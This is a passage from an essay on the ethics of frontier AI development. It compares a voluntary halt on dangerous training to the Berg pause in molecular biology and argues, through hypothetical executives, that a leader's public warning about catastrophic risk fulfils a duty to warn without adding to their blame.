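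A general halt would be much harder for Amodei than it was for Berg, whose pause lasted months in a small field, with no investors expecting a return on hundreds of billions of dollars. But like Amodei, Berg's group could not force anyone else to stop, and a rival could have used the pause to publish first. The group also let most of molecular biology continue. Frontier companies could do something on a similar scale by naming one or two especially dangerous kinds of training and giving those up before asking others to. One of the five principles in Amodei's November essay is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and he says that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following all five voluntarily. If those steps include giving up such training, they would be the closest thing in AI to the Berg letter.

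### Whether a warning adds to the blame

Amodei and Altman have said publicly that their industry could do terrible damage. If it does, they won't be able to claim they didn't know. Some people conclude that warning the public makes a leader's position worse, and a defence lawyer might well advise Hallam to keep quiet for that reason.

A leader's public warning can be evidence of blame for going ahead, but it doesn't add to that blame. Suppose two chief executives, Hallam and Reyes, both believe there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe and go ahead with the same training run. Only Hallam tells the public. Hallam's warning proves that Hallam knew the risk, but Reyes knew it too. They are equally to blame for the training run, and Reyes is also to blame for staying silent. If warning the public made leaders more blameworthy, they would have a moral reason to say nothing, which is absurd.

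A good warning fulfils the duty to warn, but it does not justify the training run. How much it helps the public also depends on whether people can get out of the way. When a quarry's siren sounds, walkers leave the footpath, and the owner can then blast without endangering anybody. But nobody can move away from a danger to the whole planet. Only governments and the companies themselves can reduce it, so a leader who warns the public and then lobbies against laws that would protect it makes it harder for people to get the protection they need.

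Moss may also keep working at the company after warning people, and the same reasoning applies to Moss's share in the training run. But Moss's resignation won't stop the run, because another engineer will take over the test scripts on Monday. Hallam can warn the public on Friday and cancel the run that afternoon.
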